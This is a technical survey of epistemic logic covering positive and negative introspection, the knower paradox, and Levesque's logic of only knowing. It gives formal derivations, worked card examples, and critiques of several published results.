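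The same reasoning would show that people often fail to know what they believe, but it assumes that introspection is as imprecise as eyesight. Tarnowski rejects that assumption, drawing on the philosopher Alex Byrne's account of self-knowledge. To find out whether you believe it is raining, you ask yourself whether it is raining. If you conclude that it is, you infer that you believe it. That inference always gives a true answer about your belief, even if it isn't raining.

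Das and Salow (2018) used Byrne's approach to defend positive introspection. On their view, a person may also go from "it is raining" to "I know that it is raining", a conclusion that is true whenever the person knows the premise. Tarnowski replies that a rule can have this property and still be bad. By the margin for error, if Magoo knows that it is not six, it will not be six a minute later. The rule "it is not six, so it will not be six in a minute" therefore gives a true conclusion whenever he knows the premise, but using it repeatedly leads to nonsense.

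Tarnowski concludes that belief has positive introspection but knowledge does not. If you believe φ, you know that you believe it. Axiom 4 would then be acceptable in K45, read as a logic of belief, but not in S4 or S5. He adds that shared beliefs can explain coordination too, since people often coordinate successfully on something false.

### Is it better to know that one knows?

If positive introspection can fail, a person can know something without knowing that they know it, and each further step of knowing that one knows is a higher grade of knowledge. Several philosophers have treated the higher grades as better knowledge. Carter and Hawthorne (2024) argue that a rule such as "believe only what is true" leads to the rule "believe only what you know to be true", then to a rule about knowing that you know, and so on. Goldstein, in *Iterated Knowledge* (2024), gives a special role to what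 a person knows at every grade.

In *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, Salow gives a counterexample to positive introspection. Ava counts 350 people in a lecture hall, which happens to be right. Her margin for error is 5, so if her count is off by n, she knows only that the true number is within n + 5 of her count. Since her count is right, she knows that there are between 345 and 355 people. But she can't rule out that there are 355, and if there were, she would know only that the number was between 340 and 360. So that wider range is all she knows that she knows.

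A trustworthy oracle now tells Ava that she did not miscount by any number from 1 to 5. The only number left between 345 and 355 is 350, so she knows that there are 350 people. She also knows that she knows it, and so on for as many levels as she knows that the oracle is reliable. In the Kripke model, the paths from 350 to 356 ran through 351 to 355, and the announcement removed those worlds.

So Ava used to know that there were at most 355 people without knowing that she knew it, and now she knows it at many levels. Yet the oracle would have given the same answer if there had been 360 people. If Ava is the fire officer and the safety limit is 355, the answer has given her no more reason to feel safe than she had before.

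The oracle eliminates most of the numbers in Ava's range and none outside it, so one might object that it undermines what she knew from her count. On Salow's probabilities, the probability of the range would fall from 91.9% to about 61%. He therefore changes the example so that the oracle also tells Ava that her count was not too high and that she did not miscount by 1 to 7. The probability then rises to 94.0% instead, and the rest of the argument works with a slightly higher safety limit.

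Salow turns this into an argument for positive introspection. Rules like those of Carter and Hawthorne seem reasonable, but if the axiom can fail, they wrongly imply that more levels of knowledge are better. If the axiom holds, everyone who knows something knows it at every level, so the rules no longer have this false consequence. The argument depends on the rules, though, and someone convinced by the example of the tree can give them up rather than accept the axiom.

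### Negative introspection and mistaken beliefs

Hintikka rejected negative introspection because, together with truthfulness, it implies symmetry. One form of symmetry is ¬K_A ¬K_A φ → φ, which means that if A cannot rule out that it knows φ, then φ is true. Hintikka thought it absurd that someone could discover facts about the world just by reflecting on the limits of their own knowledge.

Ordinary mistakes provide a more direct objection. Suppose Ava misreads a black card and is sure that it is red. She also believes that she knows it is red. She does not know this, because it is false. By negative introspection, she then knows that she does not know it, and so believes that she does not. Misreading the card has therefore left her with contradictory beliefs about her own knowledge.

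To put this in general form, write B_A φ for "A believes φ", alongside K_A for knowledge.

1. ¬K_A p → K_A ¬K_A p. Negative introspection.
2. K_A ¬K_A p → B_A ¬K_A p. What A knows, A believes.
3. B_A ¬K_A p → ¬B_A K_A p. A's beliefs are consistent.
4. ¬K_A p → ¬B_A K_A p. From lines 1 to 3.
5. B_A K_A p → K_A p. Contraposition of line 4.

By line 5, nobody can wrongly believe that they know something. One more assumption removes the difference between belief and knowledge altogether.

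6. B_A p → B_A K_A p. If A believes p, A takes itself to know p.
7. B_A p → K_A p. From lines 6 and 5.

Since A also believes whatever it knows, belief and knowledge coincide, and by truthfulness all of A's beliefs are true. In his survey of these results, Wiśniewski (2025), in *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox*, cites van der Hoek's proof from 1993 that the collapse needs all four premises. Dropping any one of them is enough to prevent it, but each has a price:

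| Premise | What dropping it allows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Negative introspection for knowledge | A may not know that it is ignorant | Blocks lines 5 and 7 |
| A believes whatever it knows | A may know something without believing it | Blocks lines 5 and 7 |
| A's beliefs are consistent | A may believe p and also believe ¬p | Blocks lines 5 and 7 |
| A takes itself to know whatever it believes | A may believe p and doubt that this is knowledge | Blocks only line 7 |

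Most philosophers give up negative introspection. Few would deny that people believe what they know. Real people do have inconsistent beliefs, but misreading a card should not be enough to cause them. If we drop only the last premise, Ava still cannot wrongly believe that she knows the card is red.

Wiśniewski adds that a logic without negative introspection can have a similar problem if it includes symmetry. With symmetry, if p is false, A knows that it does not know p. By lines 2 and 3, A then does not believe that it knows p, so B_A K_A p → p. Anyone who believed they knew Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, could cite this belief as a proof. S4 does not include symmetry, so it avoids the problem.

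None of this counts against negative introspection for belief. If K_A means belief, as in K45, then Ava "knows" that the card is red, so negative introspection does not apply to her.

### Sceptical scenarios and a reply

San also presents an argument that does not mention belief. Let b stand for "Ava is a brain in a vat, and all her experiences are illusions". If b is true, Ava does not know it. Philosophers who reject scepticism add that people who are not in vats know that they are not, and that we know this.

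1. K_A (¬b → K_A ¬b). The anti-sceptical assumption.
2. K_A (¬K_A ¬b → b). Contraposition inside line 1.
3. K_A ¬K_A ¬b → K_A b. From line 2 by distribution.
4. b → ¬K_A b. Brains in vats do not know that they are in vats.
5. b → ¬K_A ¬K_A ¬b. From lines 3 and 4.

When Ava is in the vat, she does not know that she isn't in a vat, because that is false. By line 5, she does not know that she lacks this knowledge either. The countermodel is the two-world model used earlier to separate the axioms. At w, where she is in the vat, she considers both w and v possible, and at v, where she is not, she considers only v possible.

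San shows that, given truthfulness, two weak introspection principles together imply both full introspection axioms. The first is that a person who knows φ could know that they know it, and the second is that a person who does not know φ could know that they do not. The proof resembles Frederic Fitch's proof that if every truth could be known, every truth would be known. San first proves that φ cannot be true while A fails to know that it knows that it considers φ possible. This gives φ → K_A K_A ¬K_A ¬φ, which implies symmetry and then both axioms. Someone who accepts the weak form of positive introspection and rejects negative introspection must therefore also reject the weak form of negative introspection.

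Liu (2013), in *What Epistemic Models Cannot Be*, argues that S4 is not a stable alternative to S5. Suppose an agent is at w in a two-world model, and would consider both worlds possible only at w. If it knows the whole model, it can work out by reflection alone that it is at w. In Liu's everyday version, Bill asks Ann whether she knows p. Ann asserts only what she knows, and she can't answer yes, so Bill infers that she does not know p. Ann could make the same inference, and would then know that she does not know p, as negative introspection requires. Liu concludes that an agent who satisfies S4 but not S5 cannot know its own epistemic structure.

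This is a fair description of what S5 demands, but it does not make the demand more plausible for people. If Ava reasoned this way in the vat, she would discover that she was in a vat by noticing that she could not rule it out. The example of Ann also assumes that she can tell when she does not know something, but if she were mistaken about p, she would answer yes.

### Databases and stored facts

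Negative introspection is much more natural for a simple machine, such as a program that answers questions from a fixed database. The database contains finitely many facts, so a search for a given fact always ends, and the program can always determine when a fact is missing.

*Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* makes this comparison but argues that it fails for an agent who believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent believes exactly the theorems of an undecidable logic, negative introspection would require it to recognise every non-theorem, which no program can do.

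The paper's conclusion that negative introspection is unacceptable in general is stronger than its argument supports. Algorithms can decide what follows from a formula in the propositional logics described so far, including S5 with several agents. But the difficulty does arise for a knowledge base written in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there is" and is undecidable.

Negative introspection can fail even for a finite store of facts, depending on how K_A is defined. In Pardo and Schneider's social networks, a user knows φ if φ is derivable from the user's own store. They stipulate that whenever φ is derivable, so is the statement that the user knows φ, which guarantees positive introspection. They have no such rule for facts the user cannot derive. In their example, Charlie's store contains Bob's post from the library and Alice's does not. Alice does not know about the post,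 but she cannot derive from her store that she does not know about it, so negative introspection fails.

The database appears to have negative introspection because a failed search counts as an answer. In Pardo and Schneider's system, a failed derivation does not add a fact to the store. A rule that added one would make the reasoning nonmonotonic, as in Moore's older brother example. If Alice later saw Bob's post, she would have to withdraw her conclusion that she did not know about it.

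### Self-referential sentences

Ahrenbach objects to S5 on different grounds. People can understand sentences such as "If Ava knows this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2". To include them in the logic, let ψ be a sentence for which ψ ↔ (K_A ψ → φ) is provable, where φ may be any statement, including a false one.

Ahrenbach uses such sentences to derive Löb's theorem, K_A (K_A φ → φ) → K_A φ, which Martin Löb proved for provability in arithmetic in 1955. The derivation requires distribution, necessitation and positive introspection, and S5 has all three. By truthfulness, K_A φ → φ is provable, so by necessitation K_A (K_A φ → φ) is too. Löb's theorem then gives K_A φ, and truthfulness gives φ. Since φ was arbitrary, S5 with such sentences proves every formula.

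S4, which lacks negative introspection, becomes inconsistent in the same way, so the inconsistency does not depend on that axiom. KD45 also becomes inconsistent, through its axiom that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach therefore proposes two logics of knowledge and belief without positive introspection.

This works for belief but not for knowledge, because there is a shorter derivation that uses neither introspection axiom:

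1. K_A ψ → ψ. Truthfulness.
2. K_A ψ → φ. From line 1, because ψ implies K_A ψ → φ.
3. ψ. From line 2, because K_A ψ → φ implies ψ.
4. K_A ψ. From line 3 by necessitation.
5. φ. From lines 2 and 4.

Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep truthfulness and necessitation for knowledge, so self-referential sentences make them inconsistent too. The derivation is a form of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. K45, which has neither truthfulness nor axiom D, remains consistent, but its agents then believe every statement.

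Standard epistemic logic avoids the paradox because each formula is built from shorter ones, so none can refer to itself. Ahrenbach considers this too restrictive for a logic of human knowledge, and points out that common knowledge is already circular, since if φ is common knowledge, then everyone knows that it is. But this circularity is harmless because the definition of common knowledge by reachable worlds makes that principle true in every Kripke model. By contrast, no model with a reflexive relation makes ψ ↔ ¬K_A ψ true at all of its worlds.

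### Introspection as an action

Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada treat introspection as something an agent does, whereas the arguments so far treat it as a property that agents either have or lack. Their agent starts with an arbitrary accessibility relation, so it may know something without knowing that it knows it, and their actions change the relation. After an act of positive introspection, the agent considers possible every world that it could previously reach in one or more steps. The new relation is transitive, so whenever the agent now knows something, it also knows that it knows it. Describing the result in the logic requires the common knowledge operator, applied to a single agent.

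Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada warn that such actions can have side effects, including the loss of ordinary knowledge. In the extreme case of the tree, steps of one inch connect all the heights, so after a full act of positive introspection Ava considers every height possible and no longer knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall. They also define narrower actions, which give the agent introspection about one formula or raise its introspection by one level.

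There is a similar choice of how to obtain negative introspection in the two-world model of the vat. If we add an arrow from v to w, the Ava who is not in a vat no longer knows that she is not. If we remove the arrow from w to v, the Ava in the vat finds out where she is, as Liu's agent does. The remaining option is to remove the arrow from w to itself. Both introspection axioms then hold, and neither Ava gains or loses true information about the vat. But the Ava at w now considers only v possible, so she is wrongly certain that she is not in a vat. The model therefore satisfies K45 but not truthfulness.

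## Why do the introspection axioms contradict the plainest account of only knowing?

Suppose Ava has turned over the first card and seen that it is red. If she is introspective, she also knows that she knows this, and she knows that she does not know the colour of the second card. Neither fact follows from the colour of the first card. So does she still know only that the first card is red?

According to principle (M), if A only knows φ (written M_A φ), she does not know any ψ that φ does not entail. The principle also applies when ψ is about A's own knowledge, so self-knowledge counts as knowledge beyond φ. Cramer and colleagues showed that (M) therefore contradicts negative introspection. They believed that positive introspection was harmless, but a similar derivation shows that it also conflicts with their account.

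### The contradiction with negative introspection

Let p and q be unrelated facts, such as the colours of Ava's two cards, and suppose that A knows at most q.

1. M_A q. Assumption.
2. q does not entail p. At some world, q is true and p is false.
3. ¬K_A p. From lines 1 and 2 by (M).
4. K_A ¬K_A p. From line 3 by negative introspection.
5. q does not entail ¬K_A p. At some world, q is true and A knows p.
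6. ¬K_A ¬K_A p. From lines 1 and 5 by (M).

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so M_A q is false at every world. O_A q includes M_A q, so it is false everywhere too.

The derivation uses negative introspection once and (M) twice. Line 3 applies (M) to an ordinary fact, with the expected result that if A knows at most the colour of the second card, A does not know the colour of the first. Line 6 applies (M) to A's own ignorance. Lines 2 and 5 only require the structure to contain worlds for two ordinary possibilities, and without such worlds M_A would not express "nothing more". The derivation does not use truthfulness or positive introspection. It also does not assume that A knows q, so the problem lies entirely in the upper limit on A's knowledge.

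The same conflict appears in the accessibility relation. If M_A q is true at w, then every world where q is true is accessible from w. These include a world v where p is false and a world u where A knows p. Negative introspection makes the relation Euclidean, so v is accessible from u. Since p is false at v, A does not know p at u, which is a contradiction.

### Does the contradiction affect every formula?

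Cramer and colleagues conclude that M_A φ and O_A φ are unsatisfiable for every satisfiable φ. If φ is unsatisfiable, M_A φ is trivially true, since there are no φ-worlds for A to exclude. Their derivation works for any φ for which there is some ψ such that φ entails neither ψ nor ¬K_A ψ. Most formulas meet this condition, but not all.

The simplest exception needs one agent A and one atomic fact p, which is also the setting of the first example in their paper. Let φ be ¬K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p, meaning that A does not know whether p. In K45, a world in this setting consists of a truth value for p and a set of truth values that A considers possible. The formula φ is true at exactly two worlds, one where p is true and one where p is false, and A considers both truth values possible at each. From either world, the accessible worlds are exactly these two φ-worlds, so O_A φ is true, meaning that A only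 knows that it does not know whether p.

The derivation fails here because φ entails ¬K_A p, so line 5 does not hold. No other choice of ψ makes the derivation work. If φ does not entail ψ, then ψ is false at one of the two worlds. A considers that world possible from both worlds, so φ entails ¬K_A ψ.

There are four sets of truth values that A might consider possible and two actual truth values, which makes eight worlds. Each set of worlds corresponds to a formula, so there are 256 formulas up to equivalence. Only four of them can be all that A knows:

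| Truth values of p that A considers possible | The φ for which O_A φ is true |
|---|---|
| true and false | ¬K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p |
| true | p ∧ K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p |
| false | ¬p ∧ K_A ¬p ∧ ¬K_A p |
| none | any contradiction |

The formula p is not in the table because A's epistemic state is different at each of the four worlds where p is true. K45 requires A's state to be the same at all the worlds that A considers possible.

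Suppose M_A φ is true at w, so that A considers every φ-world possible there. Under negative introspection, A also considers all the φ-worlds possible at each world accessible from w. The φ-worlds are themselves accessible from w, so M_A φ is true at each of them. So if φ is satisfiable, M_A φ is satisfiable exactly when φ entails M_A φ, that is, when φ already implies that A knows no more than φ.

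With two cards, Ava can pass this test if φ is p ∧ K_A p ∧ ¬K_A q ∧ ¬K_A ¬q, meaning that the first card is red, she knows it, and she does not know the colour of the second. If there are more cards, φ must also describe her ignorance of those. With ten unseen cards, for example, she could add a conjunct for each of the 1,024 possible arrangements, stating that she cannot rule it out.

If the language has infinitely many atomic facts, no formula can satisfy the plainest account. Any φ leaves out some atom r, so there are φ-worlds where r is false and φ-worlds where A knows r, and the derivation works with r in place of p. A second agent has much the same effect even with only one atom, because φ can nest knowledge operators only to a finite depth. Halpern and Lakemeyer use formulas of the form K_B K_A K_B K_A ... p, nested more deeply than any formula in a given set, as statements that the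 set leaves open. This requires B to consider at least one world possible. K45 also allows B to consider none, and then φ can include K_B ⊥ (where ⊥ is a contradiction), which determines everything B knows. In that case, exceptions can exist with two agents too.

Cramer and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad, but the exceptions have little practical use. A program's knowledge base normally describes the world outside the program. A formula about the outside world does not determine what the program knows, so it always fails the test.

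### The contradiction with positive introspection

Cramer and colleagues write that "no similar problems arise for positive introspection", and they build a logic that includes it. They keep only the worlds in their large structure where every agent has positive introspection and from which every reachable world has the same property. One formula then entails another if the second is true at every remaining world where the first is true. They state a theorem that this logic satisfies positive introspection, (M), and the requirement that O_A φ be satisfiable for every φ, but these three properties are incompatible.

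1. O_A p. Assumption.
2. K_A p. From line 1 by the definition of O_A.
3. K_A K_A p. From line 2 by positive introspection.
4. M_A p. From line 1 by the definition of O_A.
5. p does not entail K_A p. At some world, p is true and A does not know it.
6. ¬K_A K_A p. From lines 4 and 5 by (M).

Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, so O_A p is unsatisfiable and the theorem is false. Line 5 holds in the restricted structure because that structure contains an agent who considers every world possible. That agent has positive introspection and does not know p, even at worlds where p is true.

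A chain of three worlds shows what goes wrong. At w, the first card is red. At v, it is also red, but Ava has not looked at it and considers both v and u possible. At u, the card is black, and again Ava has not looked and considers v and u possible. With p for "the first card is red", these are the relevant options for what Ava considers possible at w:

| Worlds Ava considers possible at w | K_A p | M_A p | Transitive |
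|---|---|---|---|
| w and v | true | true | no |
| w, v and u | false | true | yes |
| w | true | false | yes |

For Ava to know only p, the first row must hold, because w and v are the worlds where p is true. But u is accessible from v, so transitivity makes u accessible from w, and Ava no longer knows p. She can still know p if she rules out v, but the card is red at v, so she can rule it out only because she knows something more than p, namely that she has looked.

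In the conference proceedings, Cramer and colleagues state the theorem without proof and refer to a technical report for all their proofs. The proof there constructs a world meant to satisfy O_A φ by making accessible exactly those worlds where φ ∧ K_A φ is true. It correctly shows that the resulting agent has positive introspection and knows φ. It then wrongly concludes that M_A φ is also true. M_A φ requires all the φ-worlds to be accessible, and the construction leaves out those where A does not know φ. The construction therefore makes O_A(φ ∧ K_A φ) true instead of O_A φ. For p, this is the last row of the table, where w is the only world at which the card is red and Ava knows it. As of July 2026, the publisher's page for the conference paper listed no correction.

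The construction still shows how much of the theorem is true. If φ entails K_A φ, the worlds where φ ∧ K_A φ is true are exactly the φ-worlds, so the proof works. If φ does not entail K_A φ, the six-line derivation works with φ in place of p. So under positive introspection, O_A φ is satisfiable exactly when φ entails K_A φ. The formula ⊤ meets this condition, so an agent can know nothing at all. The formula φ ∧ K_A φ also meets it for every φ, since K_A φ entails K_A K_A φ.

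The conflict with positive introspection is also narrower than the one with negative introspection. M_A p is still satisfiable on its own, because an agent who considers every world possible knows at most p and has positive introspection. But M_A p and K_A p cannot both hold.

Cramer and colleagues point out that introspection changes the meaning of M_A by changing entailment, but this doesn't remove the contradiction in O_A p. Positive introspection makes K_A K_A p follow from K_A p, but it does not make K_A p follow from p. Adding truthfulness doesn't change this, so the same derivation refutes their conjecture that, for truthful agents with positive introspection, O_A φ is satisfiable whenever φ contains no operator for A.

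### How other logics restrict the principle

Cramer and colleagues stress that the conflict with negative introspection comes from properties that other papers also assume. Informal descriptions of only knowing do assume them. In *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010), for instance, Belle and Lakemeyer explain that the sentences a knowledge base does not entail are exactly the ones not believed, which is (M) with no restriction on the sentences.

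The formal axioms are weaker. Levesque's logic for one agent has an axiom that Halpern and Lakemeyer label A5, which is not the same as axiom 5. A5 is N_A α → ¬K_A α, where N_A α means that α is true at all the worlds A excludes. It applies only if ¬α is a satisfiable propositional formula. If ¬α is true at some world, α cannot be true both at all the worlds A considers possible and at all the worlds it excludes, because every world is in one of these two sets.

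For several agents, Halpern and Lakemeyer extend the axiom to A-objective formulas, which are about the world and other agents' knowledge and contain no operator for A except inside another agent's operator. For example, p and K_B K_A p are A-objective, but K_A p and q ∧ K_A p are not. Belle and Lakemeyer extend the axiom in stages to formulas that contain the operators for only knowing, but keep the restriction to A-objective formulas.

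A5 yields a restricted form of (M). Suppose φ and ψ are A-objective and φ does not entail ψ, so that φ ∧ ¬ψ is satisfiable.

1. N_A ¬φ. This is M_A φ in the older notation.
2. N_A (φ → ψ). From line 1, because ¬φ implies φ → ψ.
3. ¬K_A (φ → ψ). From line 2 by A5, because φ ∧ ¬ψ is satisfiable.
4. ¬K_A ψ. From line 3, because ψ implies φ → ψ.

The restricted principle allows line 3 of the derivation against negative introspection, where ψ is p, but not line 6, where ψ is ¬K_A p. It also does not allow line 6 of the derivation against positive introspection, where ψ is K_A p. So neither contradiction arises.

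*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) uses the same restriction. In its logic, O α entails ¬K β whenever α does not entail β, but only if neither α nor β contains modal operators. This is enough for one of the paper's aims, which is to guarantee that a program does not know protected attributes of the people it makes decisions about.

An agent with both kinds of introspection loses little by this restriction because, as Halpern and Lakemeyer note, its beliefs about ordinary facts determine all its other beliefs when there is only one agent. If O_A p implies that A does not know q, then negative introspection implies that A knows that it does not know q. No further principle about self-knowledge is needed, and (M) causes trouble only because it adds one that conflicts with introspection.

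But the restriction has to come with a different clause for M_A. Under Cramer and colleagues' clause, M_A q requires A to consider every q-world possible, including those where A's own knowledge is different, which negative introspection makes impossible. Halpern and Lakemeyer avoid this by holding A's actual epistemic state fixed. The two clauses agree about plain facts such as q in the example with four card worlds, but not once the structure contains worlds that differ in what A knows.

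### Why negative introspection is harder to accommodate

Under (M), "nothing more than φ" means nothing beyond what follows from φ. One could instead take it to mean nothing beyond what follows from A's knowing φ. The principle would then be that if K_A φ does not entail K_A ψ, then M_A φ entails ¬K_A ψ.

This version is compatible with positive introspection. Since K_A p entails K_A K_A p, the principle no longer implies that an agent who knows at most p does not know that it knows p. In terms of worlds, M_A φ would require A to consider possible only the worlds where φ ∧ K_A φ is true, as in the construction by Cramer and colleagues. No further conjuncts are needed, because K_A K_A φ and all higher levels follow from K_A φ.

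The contradiction returns with negative introspection. K_A q does not entail K_A p, so if A knows at most q, A does not know p, and by negative introspection A knows that it does not know p. But K_A q does not entail K_A ¬K_A p either, because an agent who knows q may also know p. The revised principle therefore implies that A does not know that it does not know p.

| "Nothing more" means nothing beyond what follows from | Positive introspection | Negative introspection |
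|---|---|---|
| φ | contradiction | contradiction |
| A's knowing φ | consistent | contradiction |
| A's knowing only φ | consistent | consistent, but circular as a definition |

The last row gives the intended result. If Ava knows only that the first card is red, then she does not know the colour of the second, and if she is introspective, she knows that she does not know it. But this row cannot be used to define only knowing, because the definition would be circular.

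The circularity arises because negative introspection lets an agent draw conclusions from what it does not know. Crescenzi's *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (2023) gives an example based on the two-world model. Bob recognises state 1 when it occurs, but considers both states possible in state 2. Unlike Liu's agent, he does not work out from his own ignorance that it is state 2, because he lacks negative introspection. Carol has full introspection but cannot tell the states apart on her own. Once Bob has told her everything he knows, she can work out the state from what is missing.

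For an agent like Carol, then, a gap in what someone knows can lead to new knowledge about the world, which may fill other gaps. So one cannot list the gaps first and then add their consequences. Suppose A starts with only ¬K_A q → q, meaning that q is true if A does not know it. q does not follow from this formula, so A apparently does not know q. But adding ¬K_A q to A's knowledge makes q follow, so A now knows q and ¬K_A q is false. Without ¬K_A q, though, A has no reason to believe q.

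Positive introspection never causes such a reversal. If we add K_A φ because A knows φ, everything that A already knew still follows.

Moore's autoepistemic logic deals with the circularity by defining the agent's beliefs as a fixed point, meaning a set that a certain operation turns into itself. Milnikel, in *A Sequent Calculus for Skeptical Reasoning in Autoepistemic Logic*, gives the standard definition. A consistent set of formulas T is a stable expansion of φ if T contains exactly the propositional consequences of the following:

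- φ itself;
- K_A ψ, for every ψ in T;
- ¬K_A ψ, for every ψ not in T.

T appears on both sides of this definition, so we have to propose a candidate for T and check that the definition gives back the same set. For the formula ¬K_A q → q, no candidate passes. If q is not in T, then ¬K_A q is in T, so q follows and must be in T after all. If q is in T, then so is K_A q, but q doesn't follow from ¬K_A q → q and K_A q, even together with everything else in the list.

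If we give up negative introspection and keep the simple repair for positive introspection, we lose the kind of reasoning that led Levesque to introduce the operator. In Moore's example, b stands for "A has an older brother" and φ for b → K_A b, meaning that A would know about a brother. If A only knows φ ∧ K_A φ, it does not conclude that it has no brother, because this formula is also true at a world where A has a brother and knows about him. A doesn't know of a brother, but without negative introspection it cannot use that fact to rule one out.

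Cramer and colleagues suggest keeping negative introspection by replacing ordinary entailment in (M) with autoepistemic entailment. M_A φ would then require A to consider possible only the worlds that satisfy everything that follows autoepistemically from φ. For q, those are the worlds where q is true, A knows q and A is ignorant of unrelated facts such as p. Since q autoepistemically entails ¬K_A p, line 5 of the first derivation is false and the contradiction disappears. They leave the details to future work.

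## How can one introspective agent know only one thing?

Levesque's logic avoids the contradictions between only knowing and introspection by keeping A's knowledge separate from the worlds. Each world describes only the facts outside A, and A's knowledge stays the same whichever world we evaluate a formula at. "Nothing more" therefore applies only to what A knows about those facts, and introspection determines what A knows about its own knowledge.

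### Keeping A's state fixed

Halpern and Lakemeyer restate the logic in terms of situations. A situation is a pair (W, w), where w is a truth assignment that represents the real world by making each atomic fact true or false. W is the set of truth assignments that A considers possible. It is therefore A's epistemic state, and not the set of all worlds as in the Kripke models above. The operators have these clauses:

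- K_A φ is true at (W, w) if φ is true at (W, w′) for every w′ in W.
- N_A φ is true at (W, w) if φ is true at (W, w′) for every w′ outside W.
- O_A φ is true at (W, w) if, for every truth assignment w′, w′ is in W exactly when φ is true at (W, w′).

The clause for O_A follows from the other two, because O_A φ = K_A φ ∧ N_A ¬φ.

If φ contains K_A, w′ alone does not determine whether φ is true there, because a truth assignment does not specify what A knows. We also need a state for A. Levesque uses W itself, so moving to an excluded world changes the facts but not what A knows.

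Suppose Ava has seen that the first card is red, so W contains pq and p¬q. To evaluate N_A ¬K_A q, we check whether an agent in state W knows q at the excluded worlds, ¬pq and ¬p¬q. She does not, so ¬K_A q is true at both. For the same reason, ¬K_A q is true at pq and p¬q, so Ava knows it, as negative introspection requires. O_A p is also true, because W contains exactly the worlds where p is true.

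Schwering's *Reasoning about (Lack of) Knowledge* gives an example of what this adds to ordinary logic. Suppose that all A knows is (p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (p ∨ q ∨ ¬r), which is equivalent to p ∨ q. Then W is the set of worlds where p or q is true. A knows p ∨ q but knows neither p nor q. Since ¬K_A p and ¬K_A q are true throughout W, A also knows that it knows neither. A card player who knows that her opponent holds the ace of spades or the ace of hearts is in this position and needs a strategy that wins in either case.

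Halpern and Lakemeyer identify three features of the semantics that make it work:

- A's state stays fixed while we check the excluded worlds.
- The possible and excluded worlds together are always all the truth assignments, whatever A knows.
- Any set of truth assignments can be A's state, so any objective formula, meaning one with no operators in it, can be all that A knows.

### The axioms

Halpern and Lakemeyer's version of Levesque's axioms uses objective and subjective formulas. Subjective formulas combine formulas beginning with K_A or N_A using "not", "and" and "or".

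- A1. All axioms of propositional logic.
- A2. K_A (φ → ψ) → (K_A φ → K_A ψ).
- A3. N_A (φ → ψ) → (N_A φ → N_A ψ).
- A4. σ → K_A σ ∧ N_A σ, for every subjective formula σ.
- A5. N_A α → ¬K_A α, if α is objective and ¬α is consistent.

The rules are modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) and necessitation for both K_A and N_A.

A4 yields positive introspection when σ is K_A φ and negative introspection when σ is ¬K_A φ. Its N_A half expresses that A's state is fixed, since whatever is true of A's knowledge is also true at the worlds A excludes.

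A5 has to be limited to objective formulas because of A4. Suppose we applied A5 to every formula whose negation is consistent.

1. ¬K_A p → K_A ¬K_A p ∧ N_A ¬K_A p. A4.
2. N_A ¬K_A p → ¬K_A ¬K_A p. Unrestricted A5, since K_A p is consistent.
3. K_A p. From lines 1 and 2.
4. K_A p → K_A K_A p ∧ N_A K_A p. A4.
5. N_A K_A p → ¬K_A K_A p. Unrestricted A5, since ¬K_A p is consistent.
6. ¬K_A p. From lines 4 and 5.

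Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, and neither depends on an assumption, so the whole logic would be inconsistent. The derivations from principle (M) only showed that M_A q and O_A p could never be true. Limiting A5 to objective formulas disallows lines 2 and 5, because both apply A5 to A's own knowledge.

The restricted axiom still yields what we want. O_A p implies ¬K_A q by the earlier argument for the restricted principle (M), and A4 then gives K_A ¬K_A q.

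Levesque proved that these axioms are complete when there are infinitely many atomic facts, meaning that they prove every formula that is true in all situations. Halpern and Lakemeyer point out that they are incomplete when there are finitely many. For example, if p is the only atom, there is just one world where p is true, so an agent who considers p possible has not ruled out any world where p is true. ¬K_A ¬p → N_A ¬p is therefore valid, but the axioms do not prove it. For each finite set of atoms, Halpern and Lakemeyer replace A5 with an axiom that lists the relevant worlds. With Ava's two cards, the new axiom makes N_A ¬p equivalent to ¬K_A ¬(p ∧ q) ∧ ¬K_A ¬(p ∧ ¬q), which is true when she can rule out neither of the two worlds where the first card is red.

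The axioms also hold in a looser semantics, where the worlds used for K_A and the worlds used for N_A must together include every truth assignment but may overlap. The one-atom formula is unprovable because it is false in this semantics when the p-world belongs to both sets. If O_A φ is true, however, the sets cannot overlap, because φ is true at every world used for K_A and false at every world used for N_A.

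Infinitely many atoms cause a different complication, because two different sets of worlds can then give A the same beliefs. For example, removing one world from the set of all worlds does not change A's beliefs. Any formula mentions only finitely many atoms, so if it is false at one world, it is false at infinitely many. Yet O_A ⊤ is true in the full set and false in the smaller one. Levesque therefore allows only maximal sets, to which one cannot add a world without changing A's beliefs. Halpern and Lakemeyer show that this restriction does not affect which formulas are valid.

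### When the formula mentions A's own knowledge

If φ is objective, O_A φ is true in exactly one state, the set of worlds where φ is true. If φ mentions what A knows, the set of worlds where φ is true depends on the state W, so the clause for O_A becomes an equation with W on both sides. Its solutions are fixed points, which we can find by cases. We guess whether the knowledge formula inside φ is true, replace it with ⊤ or ⊥, let W be the set of worlds where the simplified formula is true, and check whether the guess is correct in that W.

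| φ | Guess | φ simplifies to | W | Is the guess correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_A p → p | A knows p | p | p-worlds | yes |
| K_A p → p | A does not know p | ⊤ | all worlds | yes |
| ¬K_A ¬p → p | A knows ¬p | ⊤ | all worlds | no |
| ¬K_A ¬p → p | A does not know ¬p | p | p-worlds | yes |
| K_A p | A knows p | ⊤ | all worlds | no |
| K_A p | A does not know p | ⊥ | no worlds | no |
| ¬K_A p → p | A knows p | ⊤ | all worlds | no |
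| ¬K_A p → p | A does not know p | p | p-worlds | no |

An agent who only knows K_A p → p either knows nothing about p or knows p, so O_A (K_A p → p) is equivalent to O_A ⊤ ∨ O_A p. In the state where A knows p, the only support for p is that A knows it. By contrast, O_A (¬K_A ¬p → p) has one solution, since it is equivalent to O_A p.

O_A (K_A p) has no solution. If A knows p, then K_A p is true at every world, so W contains every world and A does not know p. If A does not know p, then K_A p is false at every world, so W is empty and A knows everything, including p. O_A (¬K_A p → p) has no solution either, for the same reason that ¬K_A q → q had no stable expansion in the previous section.

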